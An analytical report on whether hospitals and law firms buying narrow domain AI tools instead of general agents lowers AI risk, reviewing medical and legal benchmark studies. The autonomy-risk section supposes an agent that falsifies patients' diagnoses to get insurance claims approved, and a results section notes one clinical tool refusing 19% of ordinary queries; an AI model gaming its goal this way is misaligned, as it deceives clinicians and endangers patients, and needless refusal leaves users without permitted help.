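# Whether buyer demand for narrow domain models reduces risks from general AI agents

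## What are domain models and general agents, and how could buyers' choices change risk?

Organisations such as hospitals, law firms, banks and laboratories can buy different kinds of AI for specialist work. A domain model is trained or adapted for one field, such as medicine or law. A general model handles tasks in many fields, and the most capable general models are known as frontier models. Developers can also set up a general model as a general agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a records system to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. General agents carry risks that a narrower system might not. Buyers' choices affect which systems are in use, and may also affect which systems AI companies build next.

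A hospital can buy a clinical product that gives its doctors quick, sourced answers about drugs and diagnoses. A general agent could answer the same questions and, if the hospital gave it access, also write to the insurer, book the follow-up scan and reconcile the month's invoices. In practice a hospital may use both. In January OpenAI (2026) named Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, among the first users of ChatGPT for Healthcare. In May Cedars-Sinai (2026) announced that its clinicians had OpenEvidence, a reference tool that searches the medical literature taking the patient's record into account. The announcement presents OpenEvidence as part of a wider collection of AI tools and doesn't suggest that it replaced ChatGPT. By September ChatGPT for Healthcare had its own link to Epic, the patient-records software. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026)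 includes reactions from five hospital leaders, one of them Cedars-Sinai's chief information officer.

ChatGPT for Healthcare is a domain product, meaning software sold for one field, regardless of which model it uses. OpenAI's help page describes it as an enterprise version of ChatGPT with clinical search and security controls. Yet AdventHealth, a system of more than 50 hospitals, is rolling it out to IT, finance and human resources as well as to clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Buyers can therefore learn from a product's name who it is sold to, but little about the model inside it.

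### Four things sold as specialised AI

The simplest kind of domain model to build is a general model supplied with a chosen collection of documents and some instructions. The usual technique is retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches the collection, adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, and tells the model to answer from them. The model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, don't change.

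*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built this way. It runs on Qwen3-235B, a general open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The assistant draws on the patient's data, the hospital's own documents and the medical literature. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all its clinicians, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. The assistant's medical specialization comes from the material it draws on, and Qwen3 itself remains the same general model that others use.

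Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* describes a more elaborate version. UpToDate is a reference work that doctors have used for over 30 years. Its AI edition breaks a question into parts, works out which UpToDate content it needs, checks that the content is relevant and composes an answer. It uses several language models and more than 250 pieces of clinical logic and instructions, and it answers only from UpToDate's own articles. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports the company's claim that closing off the web eliminates the chance of hallucination (a model's invention of false statements). That claim is too strong, because retrieval controls what the model reads, but the model can still misread a good passage or combine two of them incorrectly.

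Post-training, by contrast, changes the model itself. The developer starts with a base model, which has already been through its main training, and trains it further. The developer can use examples, supplying questions with good answers and adjusting the parameters until the model's answers come closer to them. It can also use reward, where a person or a program scores the model's answers and the adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians reviewed over 600,000 of its models' outputs, and that their feedback informed training. But its healthcare products run on GPT-5.2 models, which it also sells to customers with no interest in medicine, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI made a medical model or made its general model better at medicine.

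A single deal can also combine the two techniques. Sheba Medical Center in Israel is adding its own protocols and policy documents to OpenAI's platform so that answers reflect how Sheba practises, but OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). The model gets Sheba's rules through retrieval, while OpenAI does any medical post-training itself and makes the result available to its other customers too.

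A developer can also train a language model on one field's text from the start. OpenEvidence grew out of this idea. According to Contrary Research, its founding team published research in April 2023 showing that smaller models trained on medical data could outperform much larger general ones. Those general models are now several generations old. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, has since described the product as an ensemble of specialised models trained only on peer-reviewed medical literature. Taken literally, that would put OpenEvidence in this category, but the description is the founder's own and appears on the website of an investor, in Sequoia Capital's *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*.

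Some specialised systems are not language models. A weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere and computes a later one. A protein model takes a sequence of amino acids and predicts the shape the chain will fold into. Neither can write an email, whatever instructions it is given.

These differences affect which products count as specialised and which companies earn money from them. The market research firm Gartner (2025) defines specialised models as those trained or fine-tuned on data from an industry or business process (fine-tuning is a form of post-training). This definition excludes the European hospital's assistant and every other product that relies on retrieval alone. Buyers of specialised software may also still be paying for a general model. OpenAI lists Abridge and Ambience, which sell documentation software to clinics, among the companies building on its models. A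 hospital that turned down ChatGPT and bought from one of them would still be paying OpenAI indirectly.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

Capability is how well a system does a task, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and autonomy is how many steps it takes without supervision. People often confuse the three, perhaps because the best-known systems have been gaining all of them at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI by generality alone, as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, so a general model that only answers questions in a chat window fits the definition.

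Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a decision developers make, not an automatic result of capability. They grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They hold the model, tools and request constant and vary only that role. An operator plans the work and calls on the system for help with parts of it. When the user is a consultant, the system does the planning and asks for feedback, and the user may have no way to take over directly. Their example of a limited system with high autonomy is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

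Medicine has more realistic examples. OpenEvidence's DeepConsult is narrow but fairly autonomous. It analyses and cross-references hundreds of medical studies on its own and returns a report, using over 100 times the compute of an ordinary OpenEvidence search, according to Healthcare Digital's *OpenEvidence*. ChatGPT for Healthcare is broader, serving departments from surgery to payroll, but AdventHealth's physician advisers give it less autonomy. They use it to summarise a chart or draft a first rationale for a person to work from. Capability is separate from both breadth and autonomy. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that OpenEvidence's newest model, Darwin, achieved a perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions. The score reflects the model's medical knowledge, but doesn't measure how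 long people let it work alone.

The word "agent" does little to distinguish general agents from domain models. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition in research or industry. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A system that makes one call to a search tool and one that pursues an objective for hours may both be sold as agents. DeepConsult's makers also call it an agent, but its work is medical research, so it is not a *general* agent.

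### Autonomy risk and misuse risk

Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system takes harmful actions that its users and developers did not intend. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to reduce the number of refused insurance claims. The agent finds that insurers approve claims with certain diagnoses, so it starts changing the diagnoses in patients' records. The hospital did not ask for this, and doctors who later read those records are likely to believe the false diagnoses.

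Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, where it can write harmful code and find weaknesses in software, according to the Safety Report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The report puts malicious use and possible loss of control in separate categories, with loss of control under malfunctions, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

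A narrow range of tasks does not by itself make a system low-risk, for either autonomy or misuse. Autonomy risk depends heavily on what the system can act on. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The paper rates systems on a scale that combines the size of their influence with the setting in which they act. A system with only a few possible actions in the physical world ranks level with a considerably more powerful one that must work through people. By that measure, a simple program controlling an infusion pump warrants as much concern as a far more versatile adviser. The paper offers the scale as a rough guide, and the weights could reasonably be different. Narrow models can also be misused, since a model that knew only toxicology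 could still help a poisoner.

### What the claim needs

For buyers' demand for domain models to reduce risk in the world at large, four things have to be true.

1. The domain model performs well enough for buyers to choose it.
2. It replaces a general agent, instead of running alongside one.
3. It can do less harm than the agent it replaces.
4. Because these buyers have left, developers build their general models later, or the world as a whole uses them less.

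There is encouraging evidence on performance in medicine. In a blinded comparison, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three frontier models (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*), although OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and sent out the survey.

It seems less certain that buyers will replace general agents with domain models. Cedars-Sinai adopted a clinical tool four months after OpenAI had named the hospital as a customer. Since December 2026, any US hospital has been able to build OpenEvidence into its records system for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Because the product is free, hospitals can adopt it easily, but they also have no financial reason to cancel anything else.

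Whether the replacement can do less harm depends at least as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* points out that the same model can be a very different agent depending on its tools and surroundings. A general model that can only read records and answer questions may be safer in a hospital ward than a medical model with permission to place orders. The usual argument for tool-like AI relies on such restrictions, and a buyer can impose many of them without buying a domain model.

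If the domain model is good, the hospital drops its general agent, and the new system can do less harm, risk inside that hospital falls. This is the effect on use, the change in risk that comes from which systems buyers run. The effect on development is the change in risk that comes from which systems get built and how fast, and the hospital's decision may have no such effect. The developer that lost the contract still has the model and the computing power that served it. It can cut its prices and sell the same capacity to a software company, or it can use the capacity as research compute, computing power for developing future models. In the second case, losing the hospital might even help the developer build its next model. Both cases are examples of displacement, in which general capability or use reappears elsewhere after one group of buyers turns away from it.

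In a growing market, domain models can gain share without any developer losing a customer, because spending on general models can grow too. Gartner (2026) forecast that in 2026 spending on specialised models would triple, while spending on general models would double from $11.4 billion to $23.4 billion.

Total risk can rise even if every buyer who switches to a domain model becomes safer. As a crude illustration with invented numbers, suppose total risk is the number of general agents in use multiplied by the danger each one poses. If domain models replace a tenth of those agents while developers' continued improvements make the rest 20% more dangerous, total risk becomes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what it was, an 8% increase. This calculation also overstates how much reduced use lowers risk, since some harms hardly depend on the number of agents running. An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack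 needs access to only one capable model, regardless of which models hospitals use.

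## Do medical AI tools match general models?

Hospitals are unlikely to give up a general model for a medical one that answers questions worse. In 2026 two teams compared OpenEvidence with leading general models on questions that doctors had asked at work. The general models won in the first study, which took its questions from a hospital's private version of GPT, and OpenEvidence won in the second, which took its questions from OpenEvidence. The source of the questions probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it.

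### The NYU Langone study

The first team, at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two public benchmarks (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*). MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. HealthBench, which OpenAI built, consists of 5,000 health conversations. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a judge (usually another language model) checks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion carries points, and the score is the share of available points that the reply earns.

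*Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on 12 June 2026, titled *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The general models were now GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the test set held 500 questions from each benchmark. The team also added a third test, which is the most important of the three.

For the new test, the researchers sampled 100 queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private GPT while caring for patients. Six systems answered them: the three general models, the two clinical tools, and Google's AI Overview, which appears above search results. Twelve US clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three of them rated each answer, for 1,800 ratings in all. The *Peer Review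 File* that the journal released with the paper gives the averages.

| System | Average rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Every statistically significant difference was between one of the top three systems and one of the bottom three, so the study does not support ranking Gemini above Claude, or OpenEvidence above UpToDate. The gap between the two groups looks reliable, because all 12 clinicians independently rated the general models above the clinical tools. Their agreement on individual answers was much weaker, at only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

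The MedQA result is much weaker evidence, because the two systems were about level. Claude scored 90.2% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, or 451 and 448 right answers out of 500. The pattern most favourable to Claude is that it got right everything OpenEvidence did, plus three more questions. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same system one time in four. Any other pattern would make the gap less convincing.

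The clinicians' ratings also show where the clinical tools did worse. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, against 1–3% for most of the other systems. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. At a reviewer's request, they also sorted 101 notes that raters had left beside low scores, and the results only partly support that conclusion. The notes on OpenEvidence record 13 disorganised answers, far more than for any other system, and only four factual errors, about the same as for GPT-5.2 or Claude. But they also record 12 omissions of safety-critical information, which is more than a communication problem, against four each for GPT-5.2 and Claude and two for Gemini. The notes were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards, so the counts are only suggestive.

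The raters also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and the systems did not differ significantly on either. This is weak reassurance, because a test with only 100 queries per system could easily miss a dangerous answer that a tool gives once in every hundred questions.

### What the reviewers objected to

The first version of the paper relied entirely on the two public benchmarks, and one of its two reviewers thought this undermined its conclusions. OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model scored highest. Because both benchmarks were public, their questions could also have been in the general models' training data. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models from different companies, but the reviewer replied that general models were still grading general models. The researchers eventually agreed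 to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. Those ratings also address most of the concern about training data, because the 100 queries had never been public.

Another objection was that the team accessed the two groups of models differently. They sent questions to the general models through an API, which lets a program query the model directly and lets the researcher fix the settings. They typed questions to the clinical tools into a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may have shaped the answers. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. They also declined the reviewer's suggestion to match the answers for length and format, arguing that layout is part of what a clinician gets from a product. That seems right for a comparison of products, but it makes it harder to tell whether the gap came from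 the models or from how the products instruct them and format their answers.

The same reviewer argued that OpenEvidence and UpToDate are retrieval tools for looking things up, and that testing for a single free-text answer suits chatbots better. The researchers pointed out that makers of clinical tools advertise their own exam scores. Kucharski also notes in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam a year before it attacked the study's benchmarks. He asks whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly. The objection still has some force for MedQA and HealthBench, but less for the 100 queries, which clinicians wrote because they wanted answers during their work.

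For the two public benchmarks, some of the clinical tools' answers dated from September to November 2025, while the general models' answers dated from February 2026. This gap got less attention, but several months is a long time at the current pace of development. It doesn't affect the main result, which comes from the 100 clinical queries, because the team ran the clinical tools on those again in February.

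Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that after the study was published, OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction and a public apology. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for API access to power a competing in-house product and that the study appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, said that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the sample. This complaint has merit because the team released its scoring rubric and some example questions but not the full set.

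### The rival study

The preprint by Feng and colleagues, which favoured OpenEvidence, appeared within weeks. They work at the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard, Stanford and the University of Washington, and declare no affiliation with OpenEvidence. But the company helped plan the data collection and paid the physicians who graded the answers. The authors wrote the statistical plan in advance, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which.

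The authors' ties to the company have continued. In October, *JAMA* published a study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) lists Patel, Finlayson and Jena among its authors, three of whom work for the company. Patel and Jena apparently also worked on the preprint, which lists Samuel Finlayson as one of its contacts at OpenEvidence. These ties make the preprint less independent than its affiliations suggest, though they don't make it wrong.

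The team used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Each grader saw two answers side by side, on a topic from their own specialty, and chose the better one or called it a tie. The main measure was the win difference:

(wins − losses) ÷ total comparisons

A system that always won would score +100%, and one that won as often as it lost would score zero. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on the quality of its sources, at +38.8%.

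These margins are smaller than they may sound. When graders compared OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 15% of the time, and the remaining 40% or so were ties. Most of OpenEvidence's advantage came from answers that graders thought somewhat better. If only "much better" counts as a win, its lead on accuracy falls to 9.6%.

The preprint's biggest weakness is its graders. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Slightly more than half had OpenEvidence accounts, and people who like a product may recognise its style even with the name removed. Familiarity may have inflated the result but doesn't explain all of it, because OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 22.6% among physicians without an account, compared with 33.8% among those with one. Length doesn't fully explain the result either, because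 OpenEvidence led on accuracy even when its answer was shorter.

### Why the results diverge

Each team drew its questions from people who already used one of the two kinds of system. Clinicians probably take different problems to OpenEvidence than to a hospital's GPT, and a company improves its product to handle the questions it gets. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a difficult case to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each team tested one kind of system on the work doctors had already chosen it for.

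But the origin of the questions can't fully explain why the teams disagree, because their results also differ on HealthBench, whose questions came from neither group of users. The NYU team used AI models as judges, which scored OpenEvidence below the general models. Feng and colleagues gave 187 HealthBench questions to physicians, who preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14.1%.

One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that the studies used different criteria. The NYU clinicians rated clarity, where OpenEvidence did worst, but not the quality of citations. The preprint's graders rated source quality and how easy an answer was to verify, two of OpenEvidence's strengths, but not clarity. Both sets of criteria are defensible, but each favours the system that won in that study. Both studies also rated accuracy and completeness. Their results conflict only mildly on accuracy, since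 the NYU team described OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to that of the other systems. They conflict sharply on completeness, where OpenEvidence was ahead by 30.9% in the preprint, while incomplete content was the most common complaint in the NYU raters' notes about it.

The preprint also had physicians grade answers to questions in their own specialty, which the NYU team apparently did not do. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, said general models have an advantage in holistic ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. Specialists may be harder to impress with fluent prose about a disease they treat every week. This is a guess, since neither team had both specialists and non-specialists grade the same answers.

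Finally, OpenEvidence had changed between the two studies. The NYU team tested the February version on its clinical queries, and the preprint tested the mid-June version. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies, so in the second it faced a competitor with four more months of development. The preprint also used an API to reach OpenEvidence, and the company says it refused the NYU researchers that kind of access. To settle the matter, a study would need to send the same mixed set of questions to current versions of every system through comparable channels, and nobody has published such a study.

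A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), gives OpenEvidence's side some support. It measured how often following a system's advice could seriously hurt a patient. The team built 1,100 tasks from cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists, and experts rated the possible harm of 4,249 management options. Four clinical tools that use retrieval outperformed general models. The worst system's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test. One of the NYU paper's reviewers noted that in an early version of this study, the best clinical tool beat the best general model very narrowly. The general models also improved when several worked on a case together, so better software may close some of the gap.

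OpenEvidence now seems close enough to the leading general models that accuracy alone is not a strong reason for a hospital to reject it. The case for UpToDate's AI edition is weaker, because it came last in the NYU study and the preprint didn't include it. But a hospital that already uses a leading general model also has no strong medical reason to drop it for OpenEvidence, because the two seem roughly equal.

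### Whether medical training helps

None of these studies can show whether training a model on medicine makes it better at medicine, because they compare finished products, each with its own model, sources, instructions and layout. Both clinical tools are built on language models. OpenEvidence says that a "conductor" model sends each question to the most relevant of its specialised models, but it doesn't publish the details. The NYU researchers acknowledged that without those details they could not say why the clinical tools fell behind. The general models used retrieval too, since they had web search switched on in both studies.

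Researchers can isolate the effect of medical training by comparing a medical model with its own base model. Jeong, Garg and colleagues did this for seven medical language models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They chose the best instructions for each model separately, because earlier comparisons had often used wording that suited the medical model. With three worked examples before each question, the medical model significantly beat its base in only 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

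Better training can do more. Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3, its general open-weight model. In Google's own tests, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7% on MedQA, against 74.9% for the Gemma model of the same size. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 50.7% to 64.4%. These large gains brought a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines near the scores of much larger general models in the NYU study. But the gains were on an exam, and the base model had far more room to improve on it than the leading general models now have.

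The strongest case for specialisation also comes from NYU Langone. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers cite *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, as the opposing view. Oermann worked on that paper too. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models on NYU's clinical notes and web text, then fine-tuned them to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days or whether an insurer would refuse a claim. Their one-billion-parameter model outperformed fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. The information that mattered was in the hospital's own records, which no developer of a general model had seen, and the tasks called for a prediction instead of an explanation.

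These results don't really conflict. General models have already trained on medical textbooks and journals, so training on more text of this kind may add little, especially for a large model. Private records and narrowly defined predictions leave more for a specialised model to learn. If this is right, domain models have their clearest technical advantage in work like forecasting readmissions, while general models compete most closely on doctors' everyday questions.

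The advantage may also depend on how fast general models improve. One of the NYU paper's reviewers suggested that specialised tuning would become more valuable if progress in general models slowed, and the researchers agreed. MedQA scores show no sign of a slowdown, but they are now too close to 100% to measure much further progress. When OpenEvidence's Darwin got its perfect score, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Darwin's lead over Claude amounts to two of the test's 660 questions. OpenEvidence also reports leads on harder tests, including a score of 87.2% on NOHARM, but Fierce Healthcare attributes those scores to the company. Darwin is also only a research preview, and doctors who open OpenEvidence get a faster model called Osler by default.

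### From test answers to patients

Models with near-perfect exam scores can still perform poorly on realistic cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten language models on 1,536 items that physicians had written from Chinese-language material. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. They averaged 0.770 for picking out the relevant facts about a patient, 0.165 for matching those facts to the right evidence, and 0.160 for making a recommendation. An exam like MedQA mostly tests knowledge of guidelines.

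Doctors then have to decide how to use the AI's answer. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 US generalist physicians worked through cases with either AI help or conventional resources. Those with AI did better, but they often left out valuable recommendations it had given them, and *First, do NOHARM* reports that they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 patient visits in Kenyan primary care, where clinicians used a decision-support tool that ran on a language model. The tool's recommendations followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes. When they did follow its suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones. A hospital that switched to a slightly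 more accurate model would gain little if its staff followed the wrong suggestions.

There is still no good evidence that either kind of system makes patients healthier, and Ghassemi told Spichak that the evidence is insufficient to claim that any of them will. The *JAMA* study covers about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians put to OpenEvidence, but as Nonalgorithmic points out, it describes use and does not measure whether the answers were right or whether care improved. It does show that the stakes are high, because a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and between 35% and 88%, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field, where a mistake is harder to spot. Rodman regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works, and doubts that anyone expects a reference work to change outcomes by itself.

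## Do legal and financial models match general models?

Specialised legal models have beaten general ones more than once, but newer general models have so far caught up within months. The best record of this comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms and corporate legal departments. Harvey first commissioned its own legal model, then used general models from three companies in its product, and has now gone back to training models itself. It has also published scores for the same model with and without legal training, which the makers of the leading medical tools have not done. However, Harvey produced most of the scores itself, on tests that it wrote.

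### Harvey's first lead

Harvey wanted a model that could do case-law research, where a lawyer looks for past decisions that support a particular argument. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the company first tried retrieval and fine-tuning existing models, but neither was good enough. Winston Weinberg, one of Harvey's founders, said that retrieval alone could answer only very simple questions. Harvey and OpenAI then made a custom model. They started with Delaware case law and expanded to the whole US, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

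Working with ten of the largest law firms, Harvey showed lawyers the custom model's answers beside GPT-4's. The lawyers preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time. Weinberg said this was usually because they were longer and more complete, so the figure partly reflects a preference for detail. OpenAI's account omits the number of comparisons and whether GPT-4 could search case law.

Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) then offered more systematic evidence from a test built from time entries, lawyers' records of the work they bill for. As in HealthBench, answers earn points for meeting criteria that experts wrote for each task and lose points for errors such as invented facts. Harvey interprets the score as the share of a lawyer-quality product that the model completes. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024) reported that Harvey's system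 scored 74% and GPT-4o 61%.

The lead lasted less than nine months. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that seven newer models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, outperformed its original system on BigLaw Bench. The result shows that Harvey no longer needed the older models in its product. It doesn't show that a lawyer with a plain chatbot would have done better than a lawyer with Harvey, because Harvey ran the newer models inside its own software and tuned that software to each one. The company added models from Anthropic and Google, and its help page later listed only general models from those two companies and OpenAI.

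General models soon also did well without Harvey's tuning. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that base models' scores rose from about 60% in the GPT-4o generation to about 90% in the GPT-5 generation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.9% in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is far above Harvey's earlier leading score of 74%, and it leaves little room for a specialised model to show an advantage on this test.

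### How Legal Agent Bench scores a task

Most BigLaw Bench tasks involve one answer to one request, while Harvey's newer test, Legal Agent Bench, requires a finished piece of work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks across 24 practice areas. In each task, the model receives a folder of client documents and a short instruction worded like a partner's request to a junior lawyer. It has to work out which documents matter, read them and write the deliverable.

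One task concerns the fictional sale of a software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts change if its owner changes, and the model must find them, estimate the money at risk and draft a memo for the board. The memo is graded on 57 pass/fail criteria, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the files. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, since a missing risk could change the terms of the deal.

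This rule gives good work low scores. If a task has 50 criteria and a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is 0.963⁵⁰, or about 15%. With a 98% chance on each criterion, that rises to 36%. Real errors tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so the true figures are higher, but the arithmetic explains how a small improvement in quality can double a score.

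Requiring every criterion to be met also makes the test sensitive to mistakes in the marking scheme, because one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible. Vals AI, an independent AI testing company, runs Legal Agent Bench on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) notes that Harvey recently removed 17 unsolvable criteria from these tasks. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each piece of work, and the final score is the average of their pass rates.

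When Harvey released the first results in May 2026, leading models completed fewer than 10% of tasks, according to Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*. By 19 November the best general model completed more than a quarter. These are some of the 44 models on Vals AI's list:

| Model | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08% |
| Muse Ember | 25.00% |
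| Muse Spark Open | 25.00% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% |

Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of individual criteria. With only 120 tasks, a score near 27% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the order of the top few models could easily change in another run. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

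### Harvey trains its own models again

Harvey began training open-weight models on tasks of this kind almost as soon as it published the test. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that a trained version of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, met 91.3% of criteria, more than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model completed only 12.6% of tasks in full.

In August 2026 the company announced Harvey Tenet, which it made by post-training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Harvey says its researchers prepared about 1,750 practice tasks from synthetic material, public legal data and work by human experts, and used no customer data. The model attempted each task eight times, and another language model graded the attempts. Each attempt received reward for the criteria it met and the legal issues it solved, with a bonus if it met every criterion.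 Shorter work received slightly more reward, which discouraged padding.

The run used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. Harvey doesn't give the cost in dollars, but at an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the chips would have cost about $1.1 million, not counting pay for the experts and research staff. A company of Harvey's size can afford that, largely because Moonshot had already paid to train Kimi K3.

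The training raised the share of Legal Agent Bench tasks that the model completed from 10.8% for Kimi K3 to 19.7% for Tenet, according to Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, a summary of a post by Fireworks AI, Harvey's partner in the training. Tenet came second on the main test and first on a companion test of contract work. It also improved on two outside tests not used in training, which is good evidence that it had learned more than the format of Harvey's own tasks.

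One of those outside tests overstates how well Tenet does against its rivals. On APEX Agents, a test of professional work by the company Mercor, Harvey ran Tenet in its own software and compared it with other models' published scores from Mercor's software. Kimi K3, before any legal training, scored 58.8% in Mercor's software and 67.5% in Harvey's. Harvey's software also raised Claude Fable 5's score but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Tenet's standing therefore came from the software rather than the model. To its credit, Harvey published the figures that show this.

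Training apparently added little to Tenet's legal knowledge. Its scores on tests of that knowledge stayed about level with Kimi K3's, and its score on the hard questions in PRBench, which covers law and finance, rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, a difference that could be chance. Harvey attributes Tenet's gains to more detailed answers and better citations. Harvey paid for a custom model in the GPT-4 period because general models lacked legal knowledge. By 2026 the open-weight base already had that knowledge, and training made the model more careful in working through a file.

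General models overtook Tenet within three months. Seven models on Vals AI's November list scored above Tenet's 19.7%. Vals AI had revised the test since August and warns against comparing the versions, but Kimi K3 gained only about two points between them. If Tenet gained the same amount, five models would still be ahead of it, including Muse Spark Open, which reached 25% without any training by Harvey.

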